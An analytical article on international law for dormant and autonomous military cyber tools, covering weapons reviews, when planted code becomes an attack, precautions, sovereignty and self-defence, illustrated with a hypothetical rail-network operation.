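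Other US rules depend more on the meaning of "weapon". The *Law of War Manual* calls for review of weapons that employ cyber capabilities, but adds that not every cyber capability is a weapon. It does not explain how much destruction makes it one. A 2017 handbook for the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard covers devices and mechanisms intended to injure, damage, destroy or disable, and the Army's 1979 regulation used a similar test. "Disable" could bring in a tool that stops a system without breaking it. (The Army revised its regulation in September 2019, after Biller and Schmitt had compared these rules.)

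None of these definitions clearly covers an implant that only keeps access or copies files. The Air Force might therefore review State A's payload without reviewing the implant that preceded it. Because the United States is not a party to the Protocol, these requirements rest largely on policy, which a government can change more easily than a treaty.

### Tools that are finished only for one target

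Cyber tools are harder for lawyers to review than artillery shells, which vary little from one to the next. Developers often finish a cyber tool only when they tailor it to one target, as Industroyer2's developers did. A review of the general tool therefore cannot determine whether the finished version will stay within the target network, and that version may not exist until the operation is under way.

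Austria wants reviewers to consider the specific cyber environment in which a state will probably use the weapon, because cyber tools are less standardised than physical ones. This is sensible but requires knowledge of the target. Tattersall and Copeland give the example of a tool that erases an enemy's files. The reviewer would need to know how the enemy's system is built and whether it differs enough from the civilian systems connected to it. They suggest that the reviewer might restrict the tool's use if nobody can analyse how it spreads. Fitting a tool to one target can also make the review faster, because the reviewer has only one task to assess.

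Biller and Schmitt are more worried about the workload. Operators may have to alter a tool every time they use it, and they sometimes write code during an operation. If each version were a new means of warfare, lawyers would have many reviews to do and very little time for them. Most of the Tallinn experts dealt with this by accepting a less formal review by the commander's legal adviser when a unit develops a tool for immediate use.

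Including a lawyer in the planning team is probably the only practical way to review code written that morning. But the lawyer may not have the laboratory or engineers available to a formal review, and works for a commander who is waiting to act. Biller and Schmitt doubt that lawyers could always keep up, even as part of the planning team, and suggest that states might eventually have to automate legal reviews.

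A state also has to decide which parts of the tool to review. Tattersall and Copeland think that reviewers would not normally assess the steps that get a tool into a network, but would probably assess how it explores the network and identifies its target. They describe four ways to draw the line:

- A state could review everything integral to the tool's normal use.
- It could review only the parts that directly enable combat functions, which would leave out the exploit (the code that takes advantage of a flaw to get in) and the method of spreading.
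- It could review whatever engages its legal obligations, including parts that have nothing to do with the attack itself.
- It could follow the makers of safety-critical software, such as that used in aircraft, and review any part that could cause serious harm.

The last approach could cover exploits, pre-positioned components and leftover code. It seems best suited to self-spreading tools, because the code that spreads the tool determines which third parties' computers it reaches. A reviewer who looked only at the payload could approve a tool that works as intended on a railway without considering how it might spread to a hospital.

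### Reviewing an autonomous tool

Tattersall and Copeland's method for reviewing autonomous cyber capabilities has nine parts. Reviewers first describe the tool technically, including how it spreads, how it does damage, and which decisions it makes without a person. Second, they define its normal or expected use. Third, they decide whether it is a new weapon, means or method, and which of its components need review.

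In the fourth part, reviewers check whether any specific ban covers the tool. In the fifth, they apply the general rules on indiscriminate weapons, unnecessary suffering and the environment. The sixth covers other international law, such as human rights and the rights of neutral states. In the seventh, reviewers ask whether the tool offends the principles of humanity or the public conscience, which some readings of the Martens Clause, a long-standing treaty provision, require them to consider. They also ask whether having the tool is in the public interest. The eighth part covers domestic law. In the ninth, reviewers approve the tool, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The conditions might limit where the tool can run, or require the developers to retrain or rewrite it.

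Autonomy matters most in the fifth part. A reviewer who examines a rifle can presume that a soldier will use it lawfully, because a person will choose the target. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails when software makes some of those choices. The reviewer then has to examine the tool's expected use as well as the tool itself, including whether the software can distinguish military systems from civilian ones and take the required precautions. They wrote in 2021 that no algorithm could weigh civilian harm against military advantage as people do. A state can partly avoid this problem by restricting the tool to places where no such weighing is needed, such as a closed military network.

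To get evidence for the review, they propose five rounds of testing, adapted from earlier work by Copeland and Reynoldson:

1. Reviewers check the code that applies legal rules and, where the tool learns, the data that trained it.
2. They run the tool in isolation against a replica of the target device.
3. They move it to a cyber range, which is a simulated network, and change the conditions around it.
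4. They add a scale model of the physical equipment.
5. They test parts of the tool in a live environment, probably without the part that does harm.

A tool that fails a test goes back for reprogramming or retraining. The last two rounds of testing will not always be possible, because building a replica of a foreign plant takes detailed intelligence, and a self-spreading program can escape from a live test even if it carries no payload.

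Throughout the tests, reviewers look mainly at whether they can predict the tool's effects. Developers would set a measurable standard for each decision. Tattersall and Copeland give the example of 98 to 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military target. They expect states to set such standards above the legal minimum for now. They also believe that reviewers can assess a tool that rewrites its own code, provided the reviewers know what effects it will have. This condition is hard to meet, because a high score on a simulated network is good evidence only if the simulation resembles the real network, which its owners can change at any time.

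### When a change calls for a fresh review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and states generally accept that a substantial modification can make an old weapon new. With software, it is hard to decide which changes are substantial. Tattersall and Copeland suggest that a state may not need a new review if it replaces an exploit and the tool still has the same effect on the same network, but that it would need one if it changed the payload, the method of spreading or the target.

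This works well for routine repairs, but the exception for exploits may be too broad. Suppose the first exploit works only on a railway supplier's product, and its replacement works on a common office operating system. The intended effect is the same, but the tool can now enter far more computers. A safer test would cover changes to which computers the tool can enter as well as changes to what it does once inside.

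Changes that a tool learns in the field are harder to deal with, because no engineer decides to make them. Tattersall and Copeland would require a new review once a tool has adapted more than trivially, but they leave open whether to measure changes in the code or in its results. They suggest automatic alerts and locks on certain settings, and expect the review of such tools to become more or less continuous. Continuous review would be difficult for a tool that has lost contact with its operators. They note that a single-use tool is unlikely to report back, so before releasing it the state would have to limit what it can learn.

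The same reasoning applies to an AI agent when its developers replace the underlying model. The operators' instructions and the target may be unchanged, but the old test results describe a different model's behaviour. If approval depended on predictable effects, the agent should be tested again. A state that updates its models every few months could then have to repeat the tests several times while an implant sits in the target network.

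In the worked timeline, the review on day 1 takes place before State A's operators have seen inside the rail network. The reviewers can examine the general tool and test it on standard railway equipment, but they cannot build an accurate replica of the network until the implant starts sending back information after day 60. If the developers then adapt the payload to what the operators have found, Tattersall and Copeland's approach calls for further review, ideally before arming on day 200. Article 36 applies in peacetime too, so this holds whether or not State A is at war. Whether the reviewers could have foreseen the damage to the hospital on day 231 depends largely on whether they examined how the tool spreads. State A might have satisfied the wording of Article 36 on day 1 with a review that did not consider the tool's spread.

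### What states disclose

Few states disclose much about their reviews. By 2021, according to Tattersall and Copeland, 14 states had publicly acknowledged carrying out Article 36 reviews, and China, Russia, Japan and South Korea had said at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that they did too. Britain and Australia had said that their reviews cover cyber capabilities. The United States was the only state outside the Protocol that had indicated it would review cyber capabilities.

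These statements confirm only that a procedure exists. No state is known to have disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Governments have a reason to keep reviews secret, because a useful review would describe the flaw that the tool exploits and the system it can damage, and the system's owners could then repair the flaw. Some overseers see more than the public does. The US Defense Department, for example, must report its reviews of cyber weapons to Congress every quarter. Outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers look at the finished tool or only a general version of it, which is part of the case for proposals to make review mandatory or independent.

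## When planted code becomes an attack in an armed conflict

A legal review determines whether a state may use a tool at all. In an armed conflict, stricter rules apply if the state uses the tool to carry out an "attack". Commanders may not attack civilians or civilian objects, or launch an attack they expect to cause excessive civilian harm, and they must take the precautions in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol. Most of these rules do not cover spying or propaganda, because neither is an attack. Code can sit in a network for months before it acts, and whether most of these rules apply during that time depends on whether the attack begins when someone plants the code or when the code starts to do damage.

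Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. Typing a command is not violent in the ordinary sense, so lawyers look at the consequences, as they already did with chemical and biological weapons. Under Rule 92 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. This definition was Rule 30 in the earlier *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), which contains an earlier expert group's commentary on it.

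The experts agreed that the harm need not occur in the hacked computer. If operators release a dam's water through its control system and flood the land downstream, they have carried out an attack even if the control system still works perfectly. Harm to civilians counts as much as harm to enemy forces. An operation that a firewall blocks is still an attack if it would probably have done enough harm otherwise. A person who unknowingly forwards an infected email has not carried out an attack, although the original sender has. By the same reasoning, a software supplier that unknowingly passes on a tampered update is not the attacker.

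### When loss of function counts as damage

The experts disagreed about whether disabling something damages it. Some thought it does not. Most thought it does if the owner has to replace physical parts, such as components of a power grid's control system, but they disagreed among themselves about a system that works again once someone reinstalls its operating system. A few also included a system that only needs its data restored. Most would not call blocking email throughout a country an attack, although a minority expected other states to see it as one if it happened in a war.

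States are similarly divided over what counts as an attack. According to NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, an online legal case study, by mid-2024 Denmark, Israel and Peru counted only physical damage, while Bolivia, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Japan and New Zealand accepted that disabling a target can be enough. The ICRC agrees with the second group and treats an operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whether the attacker uses code or explosives.

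The ICRC has the better argument. A hospital that loses its computers cannot treat patients properly, whether technicians later replace a circuit board or reinstall software. Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), in *Twenty years on*, point out that armed forces can use cyber tools to achieve their objectives without causing physical damage. If only physical damage counted, much of what they do with planted code would not be an attack at any stage, and fewer rules would protect civilian systems from it. Some states may prefer the narrow definition because it would give them more freedom to, for example, silence a civilian broadcaster for an hour.

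The disagreement matters less when people are likely to be hurt. Denmark requires physical damage, but it counts foreseeable indirect effects, as do Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. If operators cut the power to a hospital and can foresee that patients in intensive care will die, they have carried out an attack under either definition. An operation that only switches off an air defence system is also part of an attack if aircraft then bomb the site.

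### Two views of delayed code

The 2013 commentary covers malware that acts after a delay or when a particular event occurs, and defects built into a product during manufacture. According to the position Schmitt gives first, which can be called the placement view, introducing such malware is an attack if the intended consequences are serious enough to meet the definition, whether or not the malware ever activates. Other experts held what can be called the trigger view. They accepted that an attack need not succeed, but held that it occurs only once the malware activates or the specified event happens. The commentary does not give the number of experts on each side, but its wording suggests that most held the placement view.

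Under the placement view, an implant that only copies files is not an attack, because the view depends on the intended consequences. It is unclear whether the view covers code that waits for a human command. The command could be the "particular event", but such code endangers nobody until someone gives the command. The view makes most sense for a payload that a date or condition will start, in which case the attack would begin when someone arms the payload.

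The ICRC's view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation leads to much the same result, but the ICRC and the Tallinn experts use the term differently. For the Tallinn experts, malware "activates" when it starts to act, while the ICRC means the point at which a weapon no longer needs a person. A payload set to trigger on a date or condition arguably reaches that point when someone arms it.

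The attempt to cut Ukraine's electricity in April 2022 is a useful test because it took place during a war and had 68 minutes between arming and trigger. On the placement view, the attack had begun once the operator scheduled the payload. On the trigger view, it could not begin until the payload was due to run, so if defenders had deleted the program in between, there would have been no attack, even though the attackers had nothing left to do. That conclusion seems hard to defend, because a gunner who fires a shell has attacked even if the enemy shoots it down.

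The commentary is not entirely consistent, and lawyers could cite it for either view. In one passage, the experts say that someone who plants a logic bomb (code that waits for a set moment or condition) may have many opportunities to cancel or suspend "an attack", which suggests that the attack is already under way. In another, they discuss a state that hides logic bombs in an enemy's military network before a war and approves their activation after the war starts, and they seem to regard the activation as the attack.

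States have said more about what kind of harm makes an attack than about when an attack begins, and the differences between governments that NATO CCDCOE describes concern harm. States may have to address timing soon, because a third edition of the manual is in preparation. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), reporting on a series of workshops, recorded a plan to approach states about clarifying the commentary and noted that the result would be academic work, not law. Governments' answers could still influence how the law develops. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, expects no new treaty or customary rules on wartime cyber operations in the foreseeable future, so the law will develop mainly through how states interpret existing rules.

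### Where the landmine comparison fails

Supporters of the placement view rely on a comparison with landmines. The states that negotiated the Protocol discussed whether laying a mine is an attack, and an ICRC commentary records their "general feeling" that an attack occurs "whenever a person is directly endangered by a mine laid". This gives the placement view only limited support, because a mine on an empty hillside does not directly endanger anyone until someone comes near, so the attack might begin then, rather than when soldiers lay the mine.

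The comparison still works for some code. If legal duties began only at the explosion, nobody would be there to carry them out. The same is true of an armed payload whose operators can no longer reach the network it is on.

The comparison with landmines works less well when operators still control the code. Soldiers usually have to go back to a minefield to clear it, but an operator with a working command channel can delete or disarm code remotely. As long as someone can decide whether the code does harm, there is less reason to treat the attack as having begun.

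Unlike soldiers who have laid a mine, operators can also change what they have planted. They can add a destructive payload to an implant that has only been copying timetables, or replace a payload that wrecks controllers with one that pauses them. A lawyer who dated the attack from the first implant would be judging code that operators have since changed. It would be more accurate to treat each delivery of a more harmful payload as laying a new mine.

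Code's ability to copy itself is a reason to impose duties earlier. Self-spreading code can reach places its makers never considered, whereas a mine stays where soldiers put it and they can mark it on a map. Nobody decides separately about each copy, so any judgement about where the code may go has to come before its release.

The law on booby traps, which comes from the same treaties as the law on mines, partly avoids the question of timing. It bans any use of certain traps, so a court would not need to decide when an attack began. The Tallinn experts describe an email sent to a water treatment plant worker that appears to come from the worker's doctor. Opening the attachment stops the purification process, and the sender intends the water to make soldiers ill. The experts considered this an unlawful booby trap because the email looks harmless and appears to be connected with medical care.

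This rule covers only traps designed to kill or injure, so it would exclude most planted code, such as a payload that only stops trains. On one view, it is also limited to physical devices. The Lieber Institute's *Tripwires to Trojans* argues for applying it to code, and suggests that an intention to kill could be inferred from malware designed to cut the power to life-support machines.

### When to verify the target and weigh civilian harm

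Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also give civilians effective warning of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. The Tallinn experts thought that warnings would seldom be feasible in cyber operations, because a defender who receives one can look for the code and remove it.

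These duties fall on people who *plan* an attack, so they apply before the payload starts, even under the trigger view. An officer who sets a payload to run next month is planning an attack and has to verify the target before setting the date. The choice between the two views therefore matters less for verification than it first appears.

On the placement view, planners have to verify the target before they introduce destructive code that will act by itself, when they may still know little about the network. The experts thought planners who cannot get reliable information may have to call off the attack or limit it to the parts of the system they have verified. Operators would often have to send in an implant that only maps the network and deliver the payload later. This is probably good, although each delivery gives the defender another chance to notice the operators.

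The trigger view focuses on the last moment before the effect, when information is most current. This works well mainly when a person gives the final command. The safest practice on either view is to verify the target before arming the payload and again at the last point when someone can still stop it. The experts also expected operators monitoring a target network while awaiting authorisation to report any material change to the commander.

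Secrecy limits these duties, because the experts accepted that mapping a network may not be feasible if it would reveal the operation. Secrecy matters in almost every cyber operation, so a commander could use this exception very often. Schmitt adds in his 2022 article that attackers may lack the technology to map the consequences of an attack, or that the enemy may have disguised its systems. In either case, if the information is too poor to identify a military target, the commander still has to narrow the attack or abandon it rather than guess.

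The proportionality test depends on what people could reasonably expect when they planned, approved or carried out the attack, not on hindsight. Those three moments may be minutes apart for a missile but months apart for planted code, and the expected harm can change in between. It seems fairest to judge each person by what they could have known on the day they acted, and to require anyone who can still intervene to reassess proportionality.

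The assessment includes indirect harm. The Tallinn experts gave the example of disrupting GPS, which both armed forces and civilians use, and thereby causing accidents among ships and aircraft that rely on it. Planners must also count damage to civilian systems that the code passes through on its way to the target. Inconvenience, stress and fear do not count by themselves. The experts would also exclude damage from malware that unforeseeably reaches civilian systems, for instance on a memory stick. But planners are still responsible if they fail to look into how their code spreads, because the test includes harm that they should have expected.

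The experts disagreed about how to weigh uncertain harm. The majority thought that planners should count expected harm in full and ignore merely speculative harm. A minority would have given less weight to less likely harm. The majority's approach is awkward for code that spreads, because if there is a 30 per cent chance that the code will disable 20 hospitals, planners must count all 20 or none. The minority's approach seems more sensible here, provided that planners do not use a low probability to justify accepting a catastrophe.

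### Cancelling an attack after losing contact

Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. On the placement view, an attack begins when someone plants armed code, so this duty continues for as long as the code is dormant. On the trigger view, there is no attack to cancel until the payload starts, although the planners would still have to refrain from going ahead.

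The Tallinn experts thought that anyone who starts an attack must monitor it for as long as this is feasible. In their example, logic bombs are planted before a war, and the malware later detects that the enemy has recently connected its emergency services to the targeted military network. The attacker must then suspend the attack until it can establish, perhaps through further reconnaissance, that the harm to civilians would not be excessive.

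This example depends on a working communication channel between the malware and its operators. Without one, the malware may detect the ambulances but cannot report them, and the operators cannot call off the attack. The duty to cancel still applies, but nobody can carry it out. The experts say planners should therefore examine an attack more carefully beforehand if it will be hard to monitor.

The payload could check for signs of civilian use and stop if it finds any, or it could delete itself on a fixed date. A stronger safeguard would be a payload that disarms itself unless its operators renew the order every few days, so that a broken channel would cancel the attack. Armed forces may dislike this because a defender might detect the renewal traffic or defeat the weapon by blocking the channel. But if such a safeguard is practical and the civilian risk is high, Article 57 would probably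 require it.

An attack's speed can make the duty to cancel it almost as hard to perform as a lost channel does. Schmitt predicts in his 2022 article that armed forces will come to regard human involvement in individual cyber engagements as "infeasible" because operations will move too fast for people. But a payload that finishes in two seconds may have been in place for two months, and its speed does not make it infeasible to check the target during that time.

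### Constant care outside attacks

The first paragraph of Article 57 applies whether or not there is an attack. It requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects during military operations, which include attacks and other movements and activities carried out with a view to combat. This duty would cover operators who maintain an implant in an enemy network during a war, even if the implant never does any damage. If their scans could crash old medical equipment on the same network, they would have to take that into account.

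According to the Tallinn experts, constant care means that everyone involved in an operation must remain aware of its effects on civilians and try to avoid unnecessary harm to them. This duty applies throughout the operation, not only during preparation. Because cyber operations are complicated and the people who approve them may not fully understand them, the experts recommended that planners have technical specialists available where feasible.

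The duty of constant care therefore fills part of the gap that the trigger view leaves between planting and activation. But the law does not define this duty, and it is much vaguer than the duties on attacks. An operator who never checks whether a network has started to serve civilians is probably violating it, but it does not specify how often to check or how much risk is too much. It also applies only in armed conflict, so it does not govern an implant in peacetime.

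### Precautions before and after an incident

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that precautions in cyberspace have to begin before an incident and continue after the response to it. He is writing about software that acts without prior human approval. If a hostile operation can do its damage in seconds, the victim needs to have studied the attacker's network beforehand, because there is no time to do it before responding. After the response, a software patch can sometimes repair civilian damage much faster than builders can repair bomb damage.

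He proposes four kinds of precaution:

- **Reconnaissance.** States should map the networks of possible adversaries in advance. If this requires espionage and espionage is feasible, Margulies considers it obligatory.
- **Coordination.** The software should use several methods to identify a target, so that a trick or error that fools one of them does not decide the outcome. He compares this with the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which a system acted on readings from a single sensor.
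- **Repair.** A state should help to fix the unintended damage it causes, where feasible, by supplying a patch. It could send the patch through a neutral organisation if the victims are in an adversary's country.
- **Review.** Independent reviewers, with help from civilian engineers if necessary, should study how the software behaved. They could vary its inputs to find out what led to a bad decision, and developers could then retrain it.

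Margulies would extend these duties to self-defence and to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop a violation. In both cases, a state that took the precautions would get some leeway if its response caused slightly more harm than the original incident. He acknowledges that much of this is a proposal for how the law should develop. In armed conflict, where precautions are already compulsory, he believes these measures would satisfy Article 57. That is too generous, because Article 57 requires all feasible precautions in the particular attack, and no fixed list can guarantee that.

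Margulies's main example of reconnaissance also conflicts with the placement view. In it, a hypothetical state, Arcadia, plants malware in the government networks of another, Pacifica. The malware learns how the networks operate and can strike back as soon as Pacifica attacks. Margulies calls planting it a necessary precaution, if feasible. But because the malware is set to act when a particular event occurs, planting it in an armed conflict would itself be an attack under the placement view if its response would do enough damage. Arcadia would then have to verify its targets before planting the malware that is supposed to help it verify them. Malware that only mapped the networks would avoid this problem, but it could not respond instantly.

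Coordinating methods helps only if they make different mistakes. Several models using the same outdated map of a network may all select the same wrong computer. Review will mostly protect people affected by later operations, since it comes after the harm.

Repair is the weakest of the scheme's four parts. Margulies concedes that it is the least practicable and the furthest from existing law, and he suggests that the other three might be enough. He would also let planners count less civilian harm if they expect a prompt patch, though he accepts that irreversible harm must still count in full. A patch cannot help a patient who died while a hospital's records were unavailable. Planners might also rely on a patch that never arrives. They should give a patch weight only if it is ready and tested before the attack and they have a realistic way to get it to the victims.

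Margulies's most persuasive point is that whether a check is feasible depends partly on what people did earlier. A commander who had six months to study a network should not be able to argue that there was no time on the last day to verify the target.

### The railway and the hospital

In the worked timeline, the two views differ mainly on the period between arming and triggering. The table assumes that disabling the rail network counts as damage. If disabling it causes no physical damage or foreseeable injuries, states that require physical damage might say there was never an attack.

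| Day | Placement view | Trigger view |
|---|---|---|
| 60: implant | No attack, because there is no war and no armed payload | No attack |
| 200: arming | The attack begins if a date or condition will start the payload, but this is doubtful if the payload waits for a command | No attack yet, but planners must already verify the target and weigh civilian harm |
| 230: trigger | The attack takes effect, or begins now if the payload was waiting for a command | The attack begins |
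| 231: hospital | Civilian harm from the same attack | Civilian harm from the same attack |

The duty of constant care applies from day 190, when war breaks out, even though State A does nothing new to the railway that day. If the trains start carrying refugees on day 215, State A has to reconsider on either view. It must suspend the attack if it is already under way, or refrain from starting it if it is not. If State A has lost contact with a payload set to trigger on day 230, whether it complied depends on what it did by day 200.

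The harm to the hospital in State C counts in the proportionality assessment only if State A expected it or should have. It is hard to argue that harm abroad was unforeseeable if the tool spreads by itself or arrives through a supplier with foreign customers. If patients die because the hospital's equipment fails, even states that do not regard loss of function as damage must count the deaths.

State C is not a party to the war, so it is unclear whether harm there should count. NATO CCDCOE examines a similar case, in which self-spreading malware aimed at a military command system is moderately likely to ruin one civilian computer console in the enemy state and many in a neutral one. One approach counts only the harm in the enemy state, because most of the law of armed conflict traditionally applies only in the territory of the warring parties. This approach also avoids extending a rule that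 tolerates some civilian harm to neutral countries. The other approach counts all foreseeable harm, wherever it occurs. NATO CCDCOE finds more support for the second approach, which is surely right for code that crosses borders by itself.

In that case study, the attack would probably be proportionate because the command system is so important and the civilian harm is mostly financial. It would still probably violate the law of neutrality, because the harm to the neutral state was foreseeable and more than trivial. Disabling a hospital is much more serious than ruining consoles, so State A would find it harder to pass the proportionality test, and could violate State C's neutrality even if it passed.

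Copies of the tool may still be able to act after day 231. Until the last one is gone on day 260, State A has to disarm those it can reach. The duty of constant care arguably also requires State A to tell State C how to find the others, even though this would confirm where they came from.

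## Code planted in peacetime: sovereignty, force and self-defence

Three peacetime rules might govern State A's implant during the 130 days it sits in State B's rail network before war begins. A state must respect other states' sovereignty, must not coerce them in matters that are theirs to decide, and must not use or threaten force against them. Lawyers mostly apply these rules by looking at an operation's effects, and a dormant implant has had almost none. Chung (2018), in *Nation-States and Their Cyber Operations in Planting of Malware in Other Countries*, examined each rule and concluded that the legality of planting dormant malware was unsettled. Many governments have published their views since, but they disagree.

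### Whether entry alone violates sovereignty

A state's sovereignty covers the computers on its territory, whoever owns them. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by a group of experts, concludes that a remote cyber operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or injury, or if it interferes with something only governments do, such as running elections or collecting taxes. The experts thought that loss of functionality could also be enough, but did not agree on how much. They reached no consensus on operations that cause neither damage nor loss of function, which would include planting a dormant implant.

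Oddly, the experts would call it a violation if State A's agent travelled to State B and installed the implant from a memory stick, but they did not agree on whether it would be one if an operator sent the same code from an office in State A.

In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026) sorts governments into three camps. France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorised access to a state's systems violates its sovereignty, whatever the effects. On this view, State A breaks the law as soon as it gains access. According to CCDCOE, Iran has said much the same, and China's 2021 position lists unauthorised penetration of networks among the acts that may be wrongful.

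Most Western governments accept sovereignty as a binding rule but require some kind of effect before an intrusion violates it. The official positions collected in NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* differ on what effect is required. The Czech Republic looks for significant harmful effects, and Canada says that cyber espionage does not violate sovereignty. Finland judges each intrusion by its nature and consequences. Ireland would also count interference with data, which might cover an implant, because installing one changes what is stored on the target. Costa Rica generally requires damage, lost function or interference with government, but also says that malware inside a network "remains a latent threat to its integrity" and that espionage can sometimes be a violation.

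Britain has maintained since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, so entering a foreign network cannot violate such a rule. The United States has avoided taking a firm position. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, recounts a 2016 speech in which the State Department's legal adviser said that remote operations on devices in another country were not unlawful in themselves, particularly if they had little or no effect there.

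Kurosaki believes that customary law is moving towards the French and African position. The numbers partly support this. *Mapping the Position*, a survey of government statements, counts 27 states that have set out individual positions on sovereignty in cyberspace, besides the African Union's 55 members. But custom also depends on what states do, especially those most affected, and the most capable states break into foreign networks all the time. Kurosaki answers that a state weakens a rule by claiming a right to break it, and that China and Russia have instead denied their intrusions. This answer works for China and Russia, but not for Britain, which openly rejects the rule, or for the United States, which has kept its options open. A ban on mere entry may be emerging, but it is hard to show that it already binds every state.

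### Coercion and force

Nobody disputes the ban on coercive intervention. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, explains that a prohibited operation must both concern a matter that international law leaves each state to decide, such as its foreign policy, and deprive the target state of a real choice. In one of his examples, a state uses ransomware to shut another state's only international port. This is intervention if the attacker wants to force the other state to ship its goods through the attacker's ports, but not if it only wants money.

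A hidden implant is not coercive, because State B does not know about it and can make all its decisions as before. It would become coercive if State A revealed it and threatened to stop the trains unless State B left an alliance.

The United Nations Charter bans the use and threat of force. A cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force, so an implant that only keeps access does not qualify. Iheuwa (2025), in *From Silent Infiltration to Strategic Risk*, calls this the "latency problem". He discusses a breach at the US National Nuclear Security Administration that destroyed nothing and disabled no nuclear functions. Under current doctrine, the breach was espionage or a violation of sovereignty, although an intruder in such a network may be able to do great harm later.

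A test based on foreseeable harm could cover some planted code. Marques, a cyber law researcher, argued in March 2026 that states should be responsible for effects they could reasonably have foreseen "at the time of deployment", whatever they intended. On this reasoning, a payload set to derail trains next week might already count as force, while an implant with no payload would not. But he does not define deployment, and whether planted code counts as force could depend on whether the term means placing the code or arming it.

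The ban on threats is also hard to apply to secret code. The Tallinn experts thought that a threat has to communicate something, and that merely acquiring the means to attack is not a threat. *Cyber-rattling* (Skingsley, 2024) examines whether pre-positioning could count as one. The strongest candidate is probably an implant that its owner wants the victim to find, as a warning. But if a government denies any connection with the code, it is difficult to prove that it sent a message.

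### When a victim may act first

A state may use force in self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs. The term is distinct from "attack" in the law of armed conflict, and most governments reserve it for the gravest uses of force. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, found that no state or international organisation had yet called a cyber operation an armed attack. A dormant implant is not an armed attack, so the victim's right to use force depends on whether it can treat an armed attack as imminent.

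The Tallinn experts thought that planting a logic bomb makes an armed attack imminent if the condition that triggers it is likely to occur. They compared it to laying naval mines in the target state's shipping lanes. They treated malware that waits for a remote command differently, because its owner may only be acquiring the ability to attack later. In that case they considered no attack imminent, however much damage the malware could do.

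The experts applied the test of the "last feasible window of opportunity" to cases where the owner of the remote malware has decided to attack with it. Under this test, the victim may use force once the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. Most of the experts rejected the stricter view that the attack must be about to start. In their example, a state learns that another is preparing to blow up its main oil pipeline by cyber means within two weeks. It cannot protect the pipeline because it does not know which flaw the attackers will use, but it knows where they will meet. The experts would let it strike the meeting if nothing less would work.

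Critics can reasonably object that this test invites early strikes. A defender can usually see troops or ships preparing and wait, but a payload can run seconds after a command. A defender that finds an implant may therefore always think it has its last chance to prevent an attack. It also has to judge whether the owner has decided to attack, and the code would look the same either way. Stroppa quotes the legal scholar Marco Roscini, who warned that establishing the origin, nature and imminence of a cyber attack without visible signs "may prove to be an impossible task". The International Court of Justice has never endorsed anticipatory self-defence, and some scholars reject it entirely for cyber operations.

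The necessity requirement resolves much of this objection. A state may use force only if peaceful measures would not be enough, and a defender who has found an implant can usually delete it. Force would be lawful only if the defender had good reason to think that other copies remained, that it could not find them in time, and that the owner had decided to use them. The standard should be this demanding because a state that bombs a building over a misread implant cannot undo the mistake. The test is still risky in a crisis, when officials have little time and tend to assume the worst.

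### When the breach occurs

The date of a breach matters because it determines when the victim may take countermeasures. A state may take them only to make another state stop a violation or repair the resulting harm, not as punishment. They must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and should be reversible where possible.

Articles 14 and 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility contain the rules for dating a breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the Articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers generally accept them as a reliable account of customary law. Under Article 14, if an act is complete when the state performs it, the breach occurs at that moment, even if the effects last. For example, the breach in an unlawful seizure of property occurs on the day of the seizure, though the owner may stay poor for years. If the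 act itself continues, the breach lasts as long as the act does. The Commission's examples of continuing acts include stationing troops in another country without its consent.

An implant that operators maintain and use is more like the troops than the seized property. Every day they keep it there, they are using State B's computers without permission. The case is less clear if they lose contact with it. State A is then no longer doing anything, which suggests a completed act with lasting effects, but the software it planted is still running on State B's territory.

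Article 15 covers a breach that consists of several acts. The breach occurs when a state commits the act that, together with the earlier ones, is enough to break the rule, and it then extends back to the first act in the series. The Commission had in mind rules about a pattern of conduct, such as the bans on genocide and apartheid, and it is doubtful whether sovereignty is such a rule. Canada's position gives some support for treating it as one, because Canada accepts that a series of cyber activities can violate sovereignty even if none would do so alone. But Canada still requires significant harmful effects, and implants that have done nothing have no such effects, however many there are.

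All of this assumes that planting the code is wrongful. If only its effects are wrongful, planting it is just preparation. In the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia committed the breach when it diverted the Danube, not while it was building the canal system to do so, which it could still have abandoned. A state that has planted code could argue that it, too, has only made preparations. But Czechoslovakia built on its own land, whereas State A has prepared its operation inside another country's network, which weakens the comparison.

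In the worked timeline, the date of the breach varies by several months. The table assumes that the supplier State A enters on day 45 is in another country, so that State B's own networks are not affected until day 60. (If entry alone is unlawful, State A has already wronged the supplier's country on day 45.)

| Reading of the law | Date of the breach against State B | Purpose of lawful countermeasures before the war |
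|---|---|---|
| Entry is a completed breach | Day 60 | Reparation, such as the cost of finding and removing the implant |
| Entry begins a continuing breach | From day 60 until State A gives up its access | Removal of the implant, and reparation |
| Several acts add up to a breach | When the decisive act occurs, then extending back to the first | None until the decisive act |
| Only harmful effects are a breach | Day 230 | None |

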